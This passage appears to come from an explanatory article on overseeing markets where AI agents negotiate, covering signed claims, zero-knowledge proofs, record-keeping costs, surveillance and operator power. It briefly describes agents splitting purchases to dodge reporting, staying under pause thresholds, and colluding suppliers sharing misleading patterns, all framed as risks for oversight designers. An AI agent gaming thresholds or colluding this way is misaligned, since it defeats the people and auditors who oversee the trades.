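The proposal depends on agents staying inside the market. Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment, no operator sits between the participants to draw the map or stop the trading. Platform operators would have to act together to halt agents across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted honest business.

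The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, supports work on letting agents coordinate securely without a broker through its Scaling Trust programme. If that work succeeds, companies might not need a central operator that reads everyone's messages, but each would need another way to check the others' claims.

### Proving a claim without revealing the data

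The simplest way to prove a fact without revealing the full record is a signed statement from someone both sides trust. For example, a supplier may want to know that a buyer can pay $47,600, while the buyer doesn't want to reveal its bank balance. The buyer's bank signs a statement that the account holds at least that amount. The supplier checks the signature and learns nothing else about the account. Reid and colleagues call this a verifiable claim with selective disclosure.

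A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes do this without the bank having to write a new statement for each deal. For example, suppose two balls are identical except that one is red and the other is green. Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ, without telling him which is red. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them.

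If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds would be

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Cryptographers do something similar with numbers. The finance department could sign a sealed version of the $48,000 ceiling, a piece of data that fixes the figure without showing it. The purchasing agent could then prove to an auditor that the $47,600 order was within the ceiling without revealing what the ceiling was.

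Such a proof covers only rules that a program can calculate, so it can show that a price is below a ceiling but not that an agent bargained in good faith. It also can't show whether the original data were true. If the finance department signed the wrong ceiling, as in the server example, the proof would be valid but the purchase would still be a mistake.

Repeated proofs can also reveal the secret. Suppose the supplier knows that the ceiling is a whole number of dollars between $40,000 and $60,000, and the purchasing agent is willing to prove whether it is above any figure the supplier names. The supplier can find the exact ceiling in at most 15 questions by halving the range each time, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768 and there are only about 20,000 possibilities. The agent should send such proofs to an auditor instead, or limit how many questions a trading partner may ask.

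Companies can also look for shared problems without pooling their customers' data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Companies in an agent market could search for collusion in a similar way, but this would be harder because colluding suppliers would have a reason to share misleading patterns, whereas all the banks want to catch the fraudsters.

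### Cost, surveillance and power

Cost is the most practical objection to a shared record, and people's time costs much more than storage. If a company's agents conduct 1,000 negotiations a day, with 50 messages of two kilobytes each, they produce 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. If 5% of those negotiations produce mismatched reports and each mismatch takes ten minutes to resolve, the company needs more than eight hours of work every day.

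Companies could reduce this burden by reporting only deals above a certain value, as long as they count related orders together. Otherwise an agent could avoid reporting by splitting a purchase. Companies could also report fewer fields, which would make matching easier but leave investigators with less evidence.

Surveillance is harder to avoid. Even if a repository stores no messages, a list of who deals with whom could reveal that a company is planning a takeover or about to change suppliers. Linking every agent to a verified person would also make it difficult to use an agent anonymously. A registry could reduce this problem by confirming that an agent has a verified owner and revealing the name only under a court order, but someone would still hold the list of names.

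If the repository stored only hashes of the messages, its operator could not read the negotiations. The operator also could not check whether suppliers were colluding to keep prices high, because hashes of two similar prices look unrelated. The hashes would still be good for settling disputes, so participants have to decide whether they need that more than they need to detect collusion.

A shared registry or market also gives its operator power. An operator that can withdraw an agent's identity can exclude a company from trade. It may also need to keep some of its rules secret. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger an automatic pause, so that agents cannot stay just below them. Participants then cannot check that the operator applies those thresholds fairly, but an outside auditor with access to them could.

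Participants can also accumulate power. In an experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, more capable agents got significantly better outcomes in negotiations with other agents. Their owners could spend the gains on more computing power and do even better in later deals. A market operator could counter this with taxes or limits on what one participant may hold, but this would give the operator even more control.

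Several competing registries would reduce the power of any single operator, provided they recognised each other's identities. Otherwise, a company may lose its agents' history if it leaves a registry, and records will again stop at the boundary between systems. Another safeguard is to have one body issue identities, another store the hashes, and a third hold large deals for approval, so that no single operator could identify every participant, read the negotiations and block the trades. Investigators would then have to obtain evidence from all three.
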